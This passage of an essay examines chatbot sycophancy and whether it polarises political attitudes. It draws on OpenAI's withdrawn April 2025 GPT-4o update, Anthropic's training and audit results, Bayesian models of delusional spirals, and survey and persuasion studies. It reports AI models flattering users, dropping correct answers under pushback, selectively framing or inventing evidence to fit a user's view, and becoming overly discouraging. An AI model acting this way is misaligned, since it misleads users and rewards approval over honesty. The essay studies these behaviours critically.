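Later work supports the view that human approval explains only part of sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy in 13 versions of openly available models from five families, from the raw text predictor to the released product. It found two kinds of sycophancy with different origins. One, dropping a stated answer when the user objects, was largely absent from the raw models and present in every version that had gone through later training. That training includes fine-tuning on example answers as well as optimisation for human preferences, so the result does not show that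 ratings alone are responsible.

Yao and colleagues also found that when the user's objection named a different answer, most of the trained models gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. Yielding would be sensible if the models did it only when they were unsure, since the user may know better.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days for being too agreeable. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

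The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI had made several changes at once, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers, and changes involving memory and more recent data. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but the company believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Users were rating answers to their own messages, the arrangement that Shapira and colleagues expect to produce the most sycophancy.

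OpenAI's checks did not stop the release. The update did well on the standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI went with the users' reaction, even though users' approval is a poor way to detect a model that pleases them too much. It later called this decision "the wrong call".

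The episode is good evidence that training on user approval can make a real product more sycophantic, but it was not an experiment. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and so many things changed at once that nobody can say how much the thumbs data contributed. The company had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. OpenAI gave no political examples in its account.

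### Reducing sycophancy

The same episode supports a reply to the argument that chatbots polarise political attitudes. OpenAI's main reward had kept sycophancy down before the update, and the company undid the damage in a few days. If sycophancy comes from what companies choose to reward, they can change the reward, so predictions about how chatbots will affect society should not treat sycophancy as permanent.

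Shapira and colleagues work out the smallest change that would stop RLHF from adding sycophancy. The company would subtract a fixed amount from the reward for any answer that agrees with a user's false belief. In the rent control example, subtracting 0.20 would cancel the raters' preference and return the chatbot to agreeing half the time. The correction would not remove any sycophancy the chatbot had before RLHF. Shapira and colleagues do not test it, but they cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty worked.

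Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports on about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9 per cent of them, but in 25 per cent of those about relationships and 38 per cent of those about spirituality. Anthropic then wrote artificial conversations about relationships that imitated the situations in which Claude had been sycophantic. During training, Claude produced two answers to each, and another copy of Claude, rather than a human rater, graded them against the company's written principles.

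Claude Opus 4.7, one of the models trained this way, was sycophantic about relationships half as often as its predecessor, Opus 4.6. It also improved on other kinds of personal guidance, which suggests that the training had effects beyond relationship advice. But Anthropic notes that many things change between models and does not claim that the new training caused the improvement. The study also excluded requests for general opinions, so it provides little evidence about politics.

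More recent models seem to have improved further. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5, the testing report released with the model, calls sycophancy "markedly improved" compared with Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, says that Mythos 5.1 is less sycophantic overall than earlier models. To test this, other AI models played users and probed the model in about 4,100 sessions, and a judge model scored the results. OpenAI's models have also improved on at least one test. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set*, a page that tracks benchmark results, lists a score of 14.5 for GPT-4o and 5.2 for the main version of GPT-5, where lower is better.

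These results make it hard to argue that sycophancy must grow as chatbots develop, but they are less useful for measuring how much remains. Anthropic warns that its audit scores are mainly good for comparing models, since they depend on which scenarios the testers choose, and the judge was an earlier Claude model. The company has also upgraded the model since then, as *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced in November.

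### The pressure that remains

Companies still use human preferences in training. Anthropic says in the September card that it hires crowd workers for "preference selection", among other tasks. Companies also want people to come back, and users often prefer chatbots that agree with them, so a developer that removes sycophancy may make its chatbot less popular.

Removing sycophancy may have side effects. Sonnet 5 gave slightly more "wet blanket" responses than its predecessor, which is Anthropic's term for being excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising. Mythos 5.1 also did worse than Mythos 5 on this measure and on warmth. Two models are not enough to establish a trade-off, but a company whose chatbot starts to lecture people will be tempted to make it more agreeable again. Lecturing could also weaken the case that chatbots moderate political attitudes, since Williams expects people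 to accept corrections from chatbots because chatbots do not talk down to them.

Users also apply pressure within a conversation. In Anthropic's study of personal guidance, Claude was sycophantic in 18 per cent of conversations in which people pushed back and in 9 per cent of those in which they didn't. People pushed back more often about relationships than about other subjects, and Anthropic thinks hearing only one side of a story makes it harder for Claude to stay neutral. Political arguments may well involve the same pushback and one-sided accounts, since people with strong opinions tend to defend them and rarely present the other side's case.

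Existing remedies are also poorly suited to political opinions. The penalty that Shapira and colleagues propose applies only to false beliefs, and "taxes are too high" is not false in the way a wrong date is. A company could penalise every agreement with a political opinion, but it would need software that reliably recognises agreement. Shapira and colleagues point out that agreement is difficult to detect because an answer can support a position through selective framing.

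Agreement sycophancy is open endorsement or flattery, while perspective sycophancy is framing or selecting information to fit the user's outlook without openly endorsing it. Anthropic's audit defines sycophancy as "unprompted excessive praise, agreement, or contrition", which mostly describes agreement sycophancy. A chatbot might answer a landlord's question about rent control with studies of housing shortages, and a tenant's with studies of evictions. If all the studies are real and neither answer contains praise, a judge that reads one conversation at a time would probably find nothing wrong with either.

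## How an agreeable chatbot could make its user more extreme

A chatbot that shows a landlord and a tenant different studies of rent control polarises them only if their views harden in response. People who expect this usually describe a feedback loop.

Suppose a user asks, "Isn't rent control just common sense?" The question reveals the user's view, and the chatbot replies with reasons to think it is right. If the user had opposed rent control, the chatbot would have found reasons for that instead, so its agreement is little evidence about rent control. But the user treats the reply as independent evidence and asks the next question from a firmer position ("So why do economists keep getting this wrong?"). The chatbot then adapts to that position as well.

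The loop can occur without a political subject or even a strong opinion. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) suggests asking a chatbot whether films are getting longer "or is it just me", and then whether they are getting shorter. The chatbot is likely to agree either way.

### Two users and five replies

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows how quickly such replies could add up. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

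new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. A ratio of 1.5 is modest evidence for the claim, and a ratio of 1 is no evidence at all.

Two users might disagree about the claim that rent control reduces the supply of housing. The first gives it a probability of 0.6, or odds of 1.5, and the second gives it 0.4, or odds of 0.67. An agreeable chatbot sends each user five replies supporting their view, and each user treats every reply as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 for that view. The first user's odds rise to 1.5 × 1.5⁵, or about 11.4, which is a probability of 0.92. The second user's odds fall by the same factor, to about 0.09, which is a probability of 0.08. The last column of the table shows the result if the chatbot instead sends both users the same five replies, all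 favouring the claim.

| Replies so far | First user | Second user, agreeable chatbot | Second user, same replies as the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.77 | 0.23 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.77 |
| 5 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.84 |

The agreeable chatbot widens the gap between the two users from 0.20 to 0.84, while the shared replies narrow it to 0.08. The first user ends at 0.92 either way, so they could not tell from their own conversation which kind of chatbot they had used. Researchers can tell only by comparing users who started on different sides.

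Both users also make the mistake of treating the agreeable chatbot's support as evidence. If it always agrees, a supportive reply is just as likely when the claim is false as when it is true. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and a user who knew this should not change their confidence in the claim.

### Comparison with social media

A chatbot that keeps adapting to one person can become a personal echo chamber, where they mostly hear their own views repeated. Social media can also echo people's views, but it selects from what other people have posted, which limits how closely a feed can match its reader.

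Facebook data show that what users see matches their politics only loosely. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) examined what adult users in the United States saw in 2020. The median user received 50.4 per cent of their content from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics and 14.7 per cent from sources on the other side. Only about a fifth of users got more than three quarters of their content from like-minded sources. Political material made up about 7 per cent of what the median user saw.

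A chatbot has no such limits. It can write a new defence of any position, including one nobody else holds, and address the exact doubt the user has just raised. In *An Echo Chamber of One*, an article about chatbots and psychosis, Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues (2026) contrast the largely one-way relationship between people and their feeds with chatbot conversations, in which each side influences the other at every turn. But a chatbot can offer only its own agreement, whereas social media can show people that thousands of others agree with them, which Williams considers the main way it helped populists.

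Even on social media, one-sided content does not reliably polarise people. In a three-month experiment with 23,377 Facebook users around the 2020 election, Nyhan and colleagues reduced the share of content from like-minded sources to 36.2 per cent, compared with 53.7 per cent in the control group. This had no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes, including ideological extremity and affective polarisation, and the researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more.

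Removing such content may not undo the effects it has already had. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) assigned 4,965 American users of X to either an algorithmic or a chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Users who switched to the algorithm moved 0.12 standard deviations towards conservative positions on policy and current events. Switching away from it had no comparable effect, partly because people kept following the conservative activists they had discovered through it. Neither switch had a significant effect on affective polarisation. So the Facebook result doesn't prove that echo chambers are harmless, but it is a good reason to measure users' opinions directly instead of inferring them from what a chatbot writes.

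### Evidence drawn from the user's own hypothesis

Batista and Griffiths ask how an ideal reasoner would respond to a sycophantic chatbot's replies. Laziness or wishful thinking cannot explain any errors such a reasoner makes.

In one analysis, a user has seen some evidence and tells the chatbot which hypothesis they favour. An unbiased chatbot would ignore this and supply further examples from the world as it is. With enough of them, the user would settle on the hypothesis closest to the truth. A sycophantic chatbot instead supplies examples that would be expected if the user's hypothesis were true. The user, who assumes that the examples come from the world, applies Bayes' rule correctly and grows more confident.

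Batista and Griffiths prove that a population of such users learns nothing on average:

average of p(h | d₀, d₁) = p(h | d₀)

Here h is a hypothesis, d₀ is what the user knew before the conversation, and d₁ is the chatbot's example. The left side is the probability users give the hypothesis after hearing the example, averaged over the hypotheses they might state and the examples they might receive. The right side is the probability they gave it before.

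Individual users can still change a great deal. Suppose 100 people all give a claim a probability of 0.6 and state opinions in proportion to that belief, so 60 tell the chatbot the claim is true and 40 say it is false. If the chatbot keeps giving each person examples that fit what they said, 60 will become almost certain that the claim is true and 40 almost certain that it is false. The average belief is still 0.6, but the group has split into two confident camps.

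Batista and Griffiths then tested the idea on 557 people with a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to discover the rule behind them, which was that all three were even. Many people guess something narrower, such as "increases by 2". Over three rounds, participants stated their guess, rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right, and received another sequence from a chatbot built on GPT-5.1. The chatbot had different instructions for each group.

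| How the chatbot chose sequences | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions about choosing them | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| From a random list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |

The second row describes an uninstructed chatbot, which nobody had told to persuade, challenge or validate the user. It behaved much like the chatbot instructed to confirm, and its users found the rule a fifth as often as people who saw random sequences.

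Batista and Griffiths call the two chatbots statistically equivalent, but they allowed a difference of up to 11.9 percentage points in how often people found the rule, twice the uninstructed chatbot's success rate. The confidence figures are more convincing, since the two chatbots differ by about 4 points from each other and by at least 26 from the chatbots in the last two rows. Dropout may explain some of the contrast with random sequences, because 16.1 per cent of that group never gave a final rating, compared with 1.8 per cent of the group whose chatbot confirmed their guesses.

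A fifth group talked to a chatbot that was told to praise them but not which sequences to choose, and 11.8 per cent of them found the rule. The choice of examples therefore seems to have mattered more than the compliments. Someone who guessed "increases by 2" and then saw 8-10-12 had received a valid example, but it couldn't expose the mistake. This is a very simple form of perspective sycophancy, and a company could remove all the flattery from its chatbot without reducing it.

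Batista and Griffiths think that political beliefs may be harder to shift than a belief in a number rule such as "increases by 2", because people hold them more firmly. But they think an agreeable chatbot's effect could also be stronger in politics, where companies train their chatbots heavily to avoid giving offence.

### Spirals in rational users

A second Bayesian model follows the loop over a long conversation. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, wanted to explain why some people become dangerously confident in outlandish beliefs after talking to chatbots at length. Their simulated user is unsure whether vaccines are safe. In each round:

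1. The user voices an opinion. Someone who gives safety a probability of 0.7 says that vaccines are safe 70 per cent of the time.
2. The chatbot privately receives two facts, such as the result of a study and a news report about a child's reaction to a flu jab.
3. The chatbot reports one fact. An impartial chatbot picks one at random, and a sycophantic chatbot reports whatever best supports the opinion it has just heard, inventing it if necessary.
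4. The user updates by Bayes' rule, believing the chatbot to be impartial.

The user starts at 50 per cent, and each genuine fact has a 60 per cent chance of pointing towards the truth, which gives it a likelihood ratio of 1.5, as in the example of the two users. Chandra and colleagues counted a conversation as catastrophic if the user became at least 99 per cent confident of the false answer within 100 rounds, which takes 12 more misleading replies than accurate ones. The researchers varied how often the chatbot was sycophantic and simulated 10,000 conversations at each level.

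Catastrophe was very rare with an impartial chatbot. It became significantly more common when only one reply in ten was sycophantic, and it happened in half of all conversations when every reply was. If every reply is sycophantic, nothing the user hears depends on the facts, so the first opinion they voice tends to decide where they end up. Simulated users with identical starting beliefs split into two groups, one confidently right and one confidently wrong. A chatbot that invented facts at random did less damage than one that invented them to please the user, which shows that the loop of opinion and agreement does harm beyond that of the false claims themselves.

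In the simulations, half of the users ended up with the right answer even when the chatbot was constantly sycophantic. This contradicts *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket*, a popular account of this research from United Nations University, which describes the spiral as "structurally guaranteed".

Chandra and colleagues tried two remedies. They first restricted the chatbot to true facts but let it choose which to report. This reduced catastrophes, though they were still more common than with an impartial chatbot. They then gave the user an accurate understanding of how sycophantic chatbots behave, but the user had to infer from the replies how often this one was sycophantic. This reduced the danger much further. Heavy sycophancy became almost self-defeating, because the user noticed it, stopped trusting the chatbot and stayed near 50 per cent confidence. But when between 10 and 50 per cent of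 replies were sycophantic, catastrophes remained more common than with an impartial chatbot.

Informed users were more vulnerable to a sycophantic chatbot that was truthful than to one that lied, probably because they found selectively presented facts harder to detect than lies. Making chatbots accurate may therefore not be enough to solve the problem.

The risk to informed users is strictly limited, however. People with an accurate model of their source are right at least 99 per cent of the time when they are 99 per cent sure. So informed users who start out 50 per cent sure can become 99 per cent sure of something false in at most about 1 per cent of conversations, averaged over the degrees of sycophancy they consider possible. Among a billion users that would still be many people, but it could hardly polarise an electorate. For that to happen, many users would have to fail to allow for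 sycophancy.

This effect also requires substantial sycophancy. Chandra and colleagues cite an estimate by Fanous and others that 50 to 70 per cent of replies from leading models are sycophantic. Those tests used mathematical and medical questions, and according to Batista and Griffiths, the models changed a correct answer to an incorrect one in only 14.7 per cent of cases. Neither figure measures how often chatbots slant political answers.

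Real conversations provide some evidence of a loop in which users and chatbots influence each other. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) analysed 390,447 messages from the chats of 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. A statistical model with influence in both directions fitted the messages much better than one in which the chatbot only echoed the user. Users had a strong but brief influence on the chatbot, while its influence on them was weaker but lasted longer. The largest influence overall was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. If political conversations work similarly, a chatbot that has once endorsed a view may go on endorsing it without further encouragement. But these were extreme cases, and the paper acknowledges that the order of messages cannot prove that one caused another.

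### Policy views and factual beliefs

Both Bayesian models are about claims that are either true or false, but a policy position also depends on what a person values. Someone can become 92 per cent sure that rent control reduces the housing supply and still support it because they care more about keeping existing tenants in their homes.

Greater certainty need not mean greater extremity either, but the two tend to go together. Ortoleva and Snowberg (2015), in *Overconfidence in Political Behavior*, surveyed more than 3,000 adults and found support for their prediction that people who are overconfident in their beliefs are also more ideologically extreme. This is a correlation, so it doesn't show that a chatbot that made people more confident would also make them more extreme.

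Experiments on agreement between people come closer to showing this. *Social Corroboration and Opinion Extremity* (1996) reports four studies in which people's opinions became more extreme after others agreed with them. The opinions included college women's judgements of other people's attractiveness and dental patients' judgements of how comfortable the chair was. Agreement cannot have taught the patients much about their own comfort, so it seems able to make an opinion more extreme even when it provides little evidence. If so, the loop may work on values as well as on facts. But the patients heard from the dentist or from fellow patients, and people may care less about a chatbot's agreement.

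### Whether users discount flattery

A user who knows that a chatbot is sometimes sycophantic should give its agreement less weight. Suppose half of its replies support the user automatically, and half report evidence that points towards the truth 60 per cent of the time. If the user is right, the chance of a supportive reply is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.8. If the user is wrong, it is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.7. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.8/0.7, or about 1.14. Five supportive replies would move the two users in the rent control example only to 0.75 and 0.25.

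An objection from the same chatbot would keep its full ratio of 1.5, because automatic support never produces an objection. It would take about three endorsements to cancel one objection, so a somewhat sycophantic chatbot could even moderate a user who interpreted its replies this way.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) provides the best evidence that people make some such allowance. In the study, 1,510 Americans each faced ten decisions from a set of 30, including how to invest money, how much to give a stranger, and whether to support a policy that would raise household incomes by $5,000 but cause 10 per cent inflation. Participants said which way they were leaning before making each choice. For some decisions they then chose straight away, and for others they first talked either to a chatbot designed to resemble products such as ChatGPT or to a version instructed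 to make them feel confident in their leaning.

The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, since 62 per cent of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. Yet participants who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together with the chatbot than without one. The gap narrowed about as much for decisions that depended on personal preferences as for those with a correct answer. The more sycophantic version narrowed the gap less but did not widen it. Conlon and Schwardmann also surveyed 249 researchers, of whom 82.3 per cent had predicted that AI advice would move people further apart.

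Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect some flattery and adjust for it, so that only an unusual amount affects them. In support of this, participants who used AI at least weekly converged more than the others. Participants also found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable. But if people discounted a chatbot's agreement and took its objections at face value, opposing arguments would count for more than supporting ones, and they did not seem to.

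The result counts strongly against the simple version of the loop, in which any slant towards the user pushes people apart. It is weaker evidence about politics, because the conversations lasted four minutes at most and people rarely have a party or a long-held opinion to defend when they decide how much to invest. Participants also became more confident in their decisions after talking to the ordinary chatbot, so attitude certainty could rise even as positions converge. Experiments that compare agreeing with disagreeing chatbots on political issues test the loop more directly.

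Other evidence suggests that general awareness of flattery offers limited protection. United Nations University describes experiments by Myra Cheng and colleagues in which people discussed personal conflicts with a chatbot. Those who talked to a sycophantic chatbot became more convinced they were in the right, but rated it no less objective than others rated a non-sycophantic one. Chandra and colleagues mention two men, Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, whose delusions kept worsening even after they came to suspect their chatbots of sycophancy.

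### Other sources of evidence

The simulated users in both Bayesian models hear only from the chatbot. Real users also read the news, talk to colleagues and see their own rent go up. If the user who reached 0.92 then came across five independent pieces of evidence against the claim, each as strong as one of the chatbot's replies, they would return to 0.60.

*Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) presents a mathematical model of sycophancy that includes the reliability of a user's sources, the user's biases and their liking for flattery. In the model, a belief can settle in either of two states, one of them delusional, and sycophantic feedback amplifies the user's initial view once the sycophancy passes a critical threshold. This suggests that mild sycophancy might have little effect on a well-informed person, while slightly stronger sycophancy could have a much larger one.

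Outside evidence helps less if the user asks the chatbot what is wrong with each unwelcome article, or if the user's friends and newspapers share the user's leanings. How much it helps also depends on the issue. Five agreeable replies about abortion add little to thirty years of hearing arguments about it, but five about zoning rules may be all that a person new to the subject has to go on. The loop should therefore be strongest on unfamiliar issues, although many users will not yet have a view on those issues for the chatbot to confirm.

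## The case that chatbots will change little

Those who hope chatbots will moderate political attitudes and those who fear they will polarise them both assume that people often discuss politics with chatbots and think differently afterwards. Some political scientists doubt both assumptions.

Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, make the main case for small effects. Brendan Nyhan, the first author, also led the Facebook experiment in which seeing less like-minded content had no measurable effect on people's attitudes. The argument has four steps:

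1. Most people consume relatively little political news, and this will remain true even when AI use is widespread.
2. AI is more likely to reinforce people's existing patterns of exposure and behaviour than to transform how they understand politics.
3. It is difficult to change public opinion durably and on a large scale.
4. Fears about AI's effects on what people see and believe are therefore likely to outstrip reality.

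*Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* does predict that AI will affect politics in other ways. AI makes it easier for groups with few resources to monitor people and produce material, and governments that control its development may build their preferred narratives into it. Building in those narratives would be a form of shared-source convergence in which the government chooses what everyone converges on.

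The claim that people follow little political news is plausible, but it seems less true around elections. *Americans' Complicated Relationship With News* (Eddy, Lipka and colleagues, 2026) reports that Americans disagree about whether following the news is important, and that many say they come across news without looking for it. Yet *How Americans Followed the 2026 Midterm Results* (Shearer, Lipka and Matsa, 2026) reports that 90 per cent had heard the results of the November 2026 midterm elections, and that most had looked for them. People who ignore politics for most of the year may still ask a chatbot about it in the week they vote. They also have less knowledge to check its answer against than someone who reads the news every day.

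The claim that chatbots will reinforce existing habits could mean two things. One is that people who already follow politics will ask chatbots about it while everyone else uses them for other things, such as recipes, in which case little changes. The other is that people will keep seeking out views they share, as when a conservative swaps a conservative website for a chatbot that agrees with him. People who worry about sycophancy expect this too, so on the second reading the two sides disagree mostly about how large the effect will be.

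Experiments on social media, including the Facebook study, support the claim that opinions are hard to shift. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) manipulated YouTube recommendations in four experiments with nearly 9,000 people. They created the "filter bubbles" and "rabbit holes" that many writers blame for polarisation, and found only limited effects. The experiment on X is a partial exception, since its algorithm moved people's policy positions to the right. But all of these studies tested feeds rather than conversations.

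### How many people ask chatbots about politics

The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,273 American adults in mid-October 2026, and only 8 per cent said they were using chatbots for information about that year's elections (Van Green 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*). The share was 11 per cent among adults under 50 and 4 per cent among older people, according to a local news report, *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026). About three quarters of those who used chatbots for election information wanted to know candidates' positions, and 71 per cent were checking something they had heard or read. Forty per cent, or about 3 per cent of all adults, wanted suggestions about how to choose whom to vote for.

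Other surveys give much higher figures. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), by Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, puts the range at 8 to 40 per cent of American adults, "depending on how you ask". The higher figure comes from the National Conference on Citizenship and the Carter Center, two American civic organisations.

Estimates of how many people use chatbots for news or politics differ partly because they count different amounts of use. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports that when Pew asked in August 2026 how often people got news from chatbots, 3 per cent said often, 12 per cent sometimes, 20 per cent rarely and 65 per cent never. The share of Americans who get news this way is therefore 3, 15 or 35 per cent, depending on whether occasional and rare use count. Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026) found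 that 56 per cent of adults never use chatbots to inform themselves about politics. That leaves up to 44 per cent who do so at least occasionally, which is close to the highest estimate for elections.

Estimates of how many people use chatbots for politics also depend on the subject and format of the question. *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,499 eligible voters taken just after Britain's general election of July 2024. When asked where they had got political information, 9 per cent named chatbots, compared with 54 per cent for television and 36 per cent for social media. But when the 1,024 chatbot users were asked what they had used chatbots for, 32 per cent chose current affairs or political issues. That is about 328 people, or 13 per cent of the whole sample. The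 two figures may differ because somebody who once asked a chatbot about immigration doesn't think of it as a source of political news. In Pew's October survey only 15 per cent of chatbot users were looking for election information, but that is a narrower subject than current affairs.

Asking people about their plans rather than their behaviour can give different results again. In a May 2026 poll of 1,892 registered voters, 15 per cent planned to seek political information from chatbots (caucusai, 2026, *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*).

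Finally, people encounter AI answers without opening a chatbot. About 77 per cent of American adults see AI summaries in search results at least sometimes (Eddy, 2026, *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*), so surveys that include AI search should find more use. In research by the British think tank Demos, cited in the newsletter anchorchange, one in five UK adults reported using a chatbot or an AI search service for information around the time of the Scottish election. A summary can spread the same information to many people, as shared-source convergence requires, but unlike a conversation, it leaves little room for the user to argue or the AI to flatter.

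As a guide to changes in attitudes, 8 per cent is probably too low and 40 per cent too high. The lower figure can miss people who ask about tariffs or abortion without thinking of an election. The higher figure may include people who only wanted practical help. In Pew's survey, 40 per cent of the election users asked about things like registration, polling places or postal voting, and the answers are unlikely to change anyone's opinions.

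Chatbot use is also growing. Haner reports that the share of Americans who get news from chatbots at least sometimes rose from 9 to 15 per cent in a year. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that about half of adults used chatbots for any purpose in February 2026, up from a third in August 2024, although Pew changed its question in between. The case for small effects is therefore stronger for 2026 than for later years.

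### How small effects become smaller

Even if a conversation changes the people who have it, the effect on the whole population is diluted by everyone who does not:

average shift in the population = share of people who have conversations × average shift among them

If 10 per cent of adults discuss politics with a chatbot and each moves 0.1 standard deviations in the same direction, the population average moves by 0.10 × 0.1, or 0.01 standard deviations. On a scale from 0 to 10 with a standard deviation of 3 points, that is 0.03 points. The table shows the result for other combinations, in standard deviations.

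| Share who have conversations | Each moves 0.05 | Each moves 0.1 | Each moves 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 0.004 | 0.008 | 0.024 |
| 10% | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.030 |
| 40% | 0.020 | 0.040 | 0.120 |
| 100% | 0.050 | 0.100 | 0.300 |

Dilution also shrinks any effect on polarisation. Suppose a sycophantic chatbot moves its Democratic users 0.1 standard deviations to the left and its Republican users 0.1 to the right. If 10 per cent of each party uses it, each party's average moves outward by 0.01 and the gap between the parties grows by 0.02. A chatbot that moved both groups towards the centre by the same amount would shrink the gap by 0.02.

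Changes this small would be hard to detect in opinion polls. A simple random sample of 5,273 people, the size of Pew's October survey, gives an average with a standard error of about 0.014 standard deviations, so the sampling error would typically be larger than the 0.01 shift in the example. If polls show no sign that chatbots have changed public opinion, chatbots may have had no effect, or a modest effect on a minority.

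A small average shift can still matter. If voters' preferences between two candidates follow a bell curve centred on indifference, a shift of 0.01 standard deviations moves about 0.4 per cent of voters from one candidate to the other. That changes the margin by 0.8 percentage points, enough to decide a very close election. But this requires chatbots to push people in the same direction. If they push each side further towards its own candidate, few people will change their vote.

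The calculation also assumes that chatbots don't affect people who never use them, although users may repeat what they have read to friends and family. Pew's figures suggest that young people use chatbots for politics almost three times as often as older people, so opinions could change noticeably among the young while the national average barely moves.

### What chatbots can do when told to persuade

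Persuasion experiments offer direct evidence against the claim that opinions are hard to change. In a 2025 Nature study, Lin and colleagues had people talk to a chatbot that argued for one of the leading candidates in an election. A chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. The effects were larger than researchers usually find for video advertisements.

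In the Science experiments mentioned earlier, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) compared 19 language models to find out what makes chatbots persuasive, and checked the accuracy of more than 466,000 of their claims. Additional training for persuasion made a model up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and the choice of instructions made it up to 27 per cent more persuasive. Tailoring arguments to the individual and using larger models made less difference. The successful methods worked by adding information, but they also made the models less accurate.

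These results make it hard to argue that people ignore what chatbots say. Someone who expects chatbots to change little can still accept them, because the experiments measure how persuasive a chatbot can be, which differs in several ways from how much ordinary use changes people's attitudes.

The researchers chose the chatbot's goal. A chatbot instructed to support Harris gives the best arguments it can for her and keeps returning to them. A chatbot without such instructions may describe both candidates' tax plans when asked about them, and any slant will usually be weaker than open advocacy.

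The researchers also chose who had a political conversation and what it was about. Outside an experiment, people decide this themselves, and most never ask a chatbot about politics. If 8 per cent of likely Trump voters had the conversation that Lin and colleagues tested, and it moved them by the same 3.9 points on average, the average among all likely Trump voters would move by about 0.3 points on the 100-point scale (0.08 × 3.9). People who seek out such a conversation may also differ from those whom researchers recruit, either because they are undecided and easy to persuade or because they are committed and looking for arguments for their side.

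Outside experiments, chatbots often replace other sources of information, so their effect should be compared with that of whatever people would have read instead. Luettgau and colleagues made this comparison and found that researching an issue with a chatbot changed beliefs about as much as searching the internet did. The people in their survey who had used chatbots for politics were split roughly evenly on whether this had influenced their perspective. Forty per cent reported an influence on their voting intentions, but for most of them this was encouragement to vote at all. These answers are only weak evidence either way, because people are not always good judges of what has influenced them.

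Whether such persuasion narrows political differences depends on whom it reaches. A pro-Harris chatbot that persuades Trump voters brings them closer to Harris voters, but if each campaign's chatbot attracted mainly its own supporters, the two sides could move further apart.

Ordinary chatbots may still influence people without anyone instructing them to. David Rand, one of the researchers behind the Nature study, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that models are persuasive because they "come up with facts or factual claims and are just good clear explainers", and ordinary chatbots do this too. Researchers and AI companies also expect campaigns to create chatbots that voters can question directly. These would be much like the chatbots in the experiments, though voters would know which side had built them.

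Rand used AI before a local school board election, uploading an hour-long video of a campaign forum and asking which candidates suited him best. Few voters would watch the whole video, and many know almost nothing about the candidates for such offices. The case for small effects is weakest in contests like this, where one chatbot answer may be most of what a voter hears about the candidates. It is strongest in a presidential election, where voters have also seen years of news and advertising.

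## Whether chatbots adapt political answers to the user

To be a personal echo chamber rather than a shared source, a chatbot would have to give people with different politics different answers. Researchers can check this by comparing the answers that different people receive, without measuring anyone's opinions. Burn-Murdoch's simulated voters got moderate replies even when the chatbot knew their leanings. Three other, more detailed audits from 2026 found results ranging from a slant that few readers would notice to chatbots agreeing with users in most conversations.

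### ChatGPT's memory before the midterm elections

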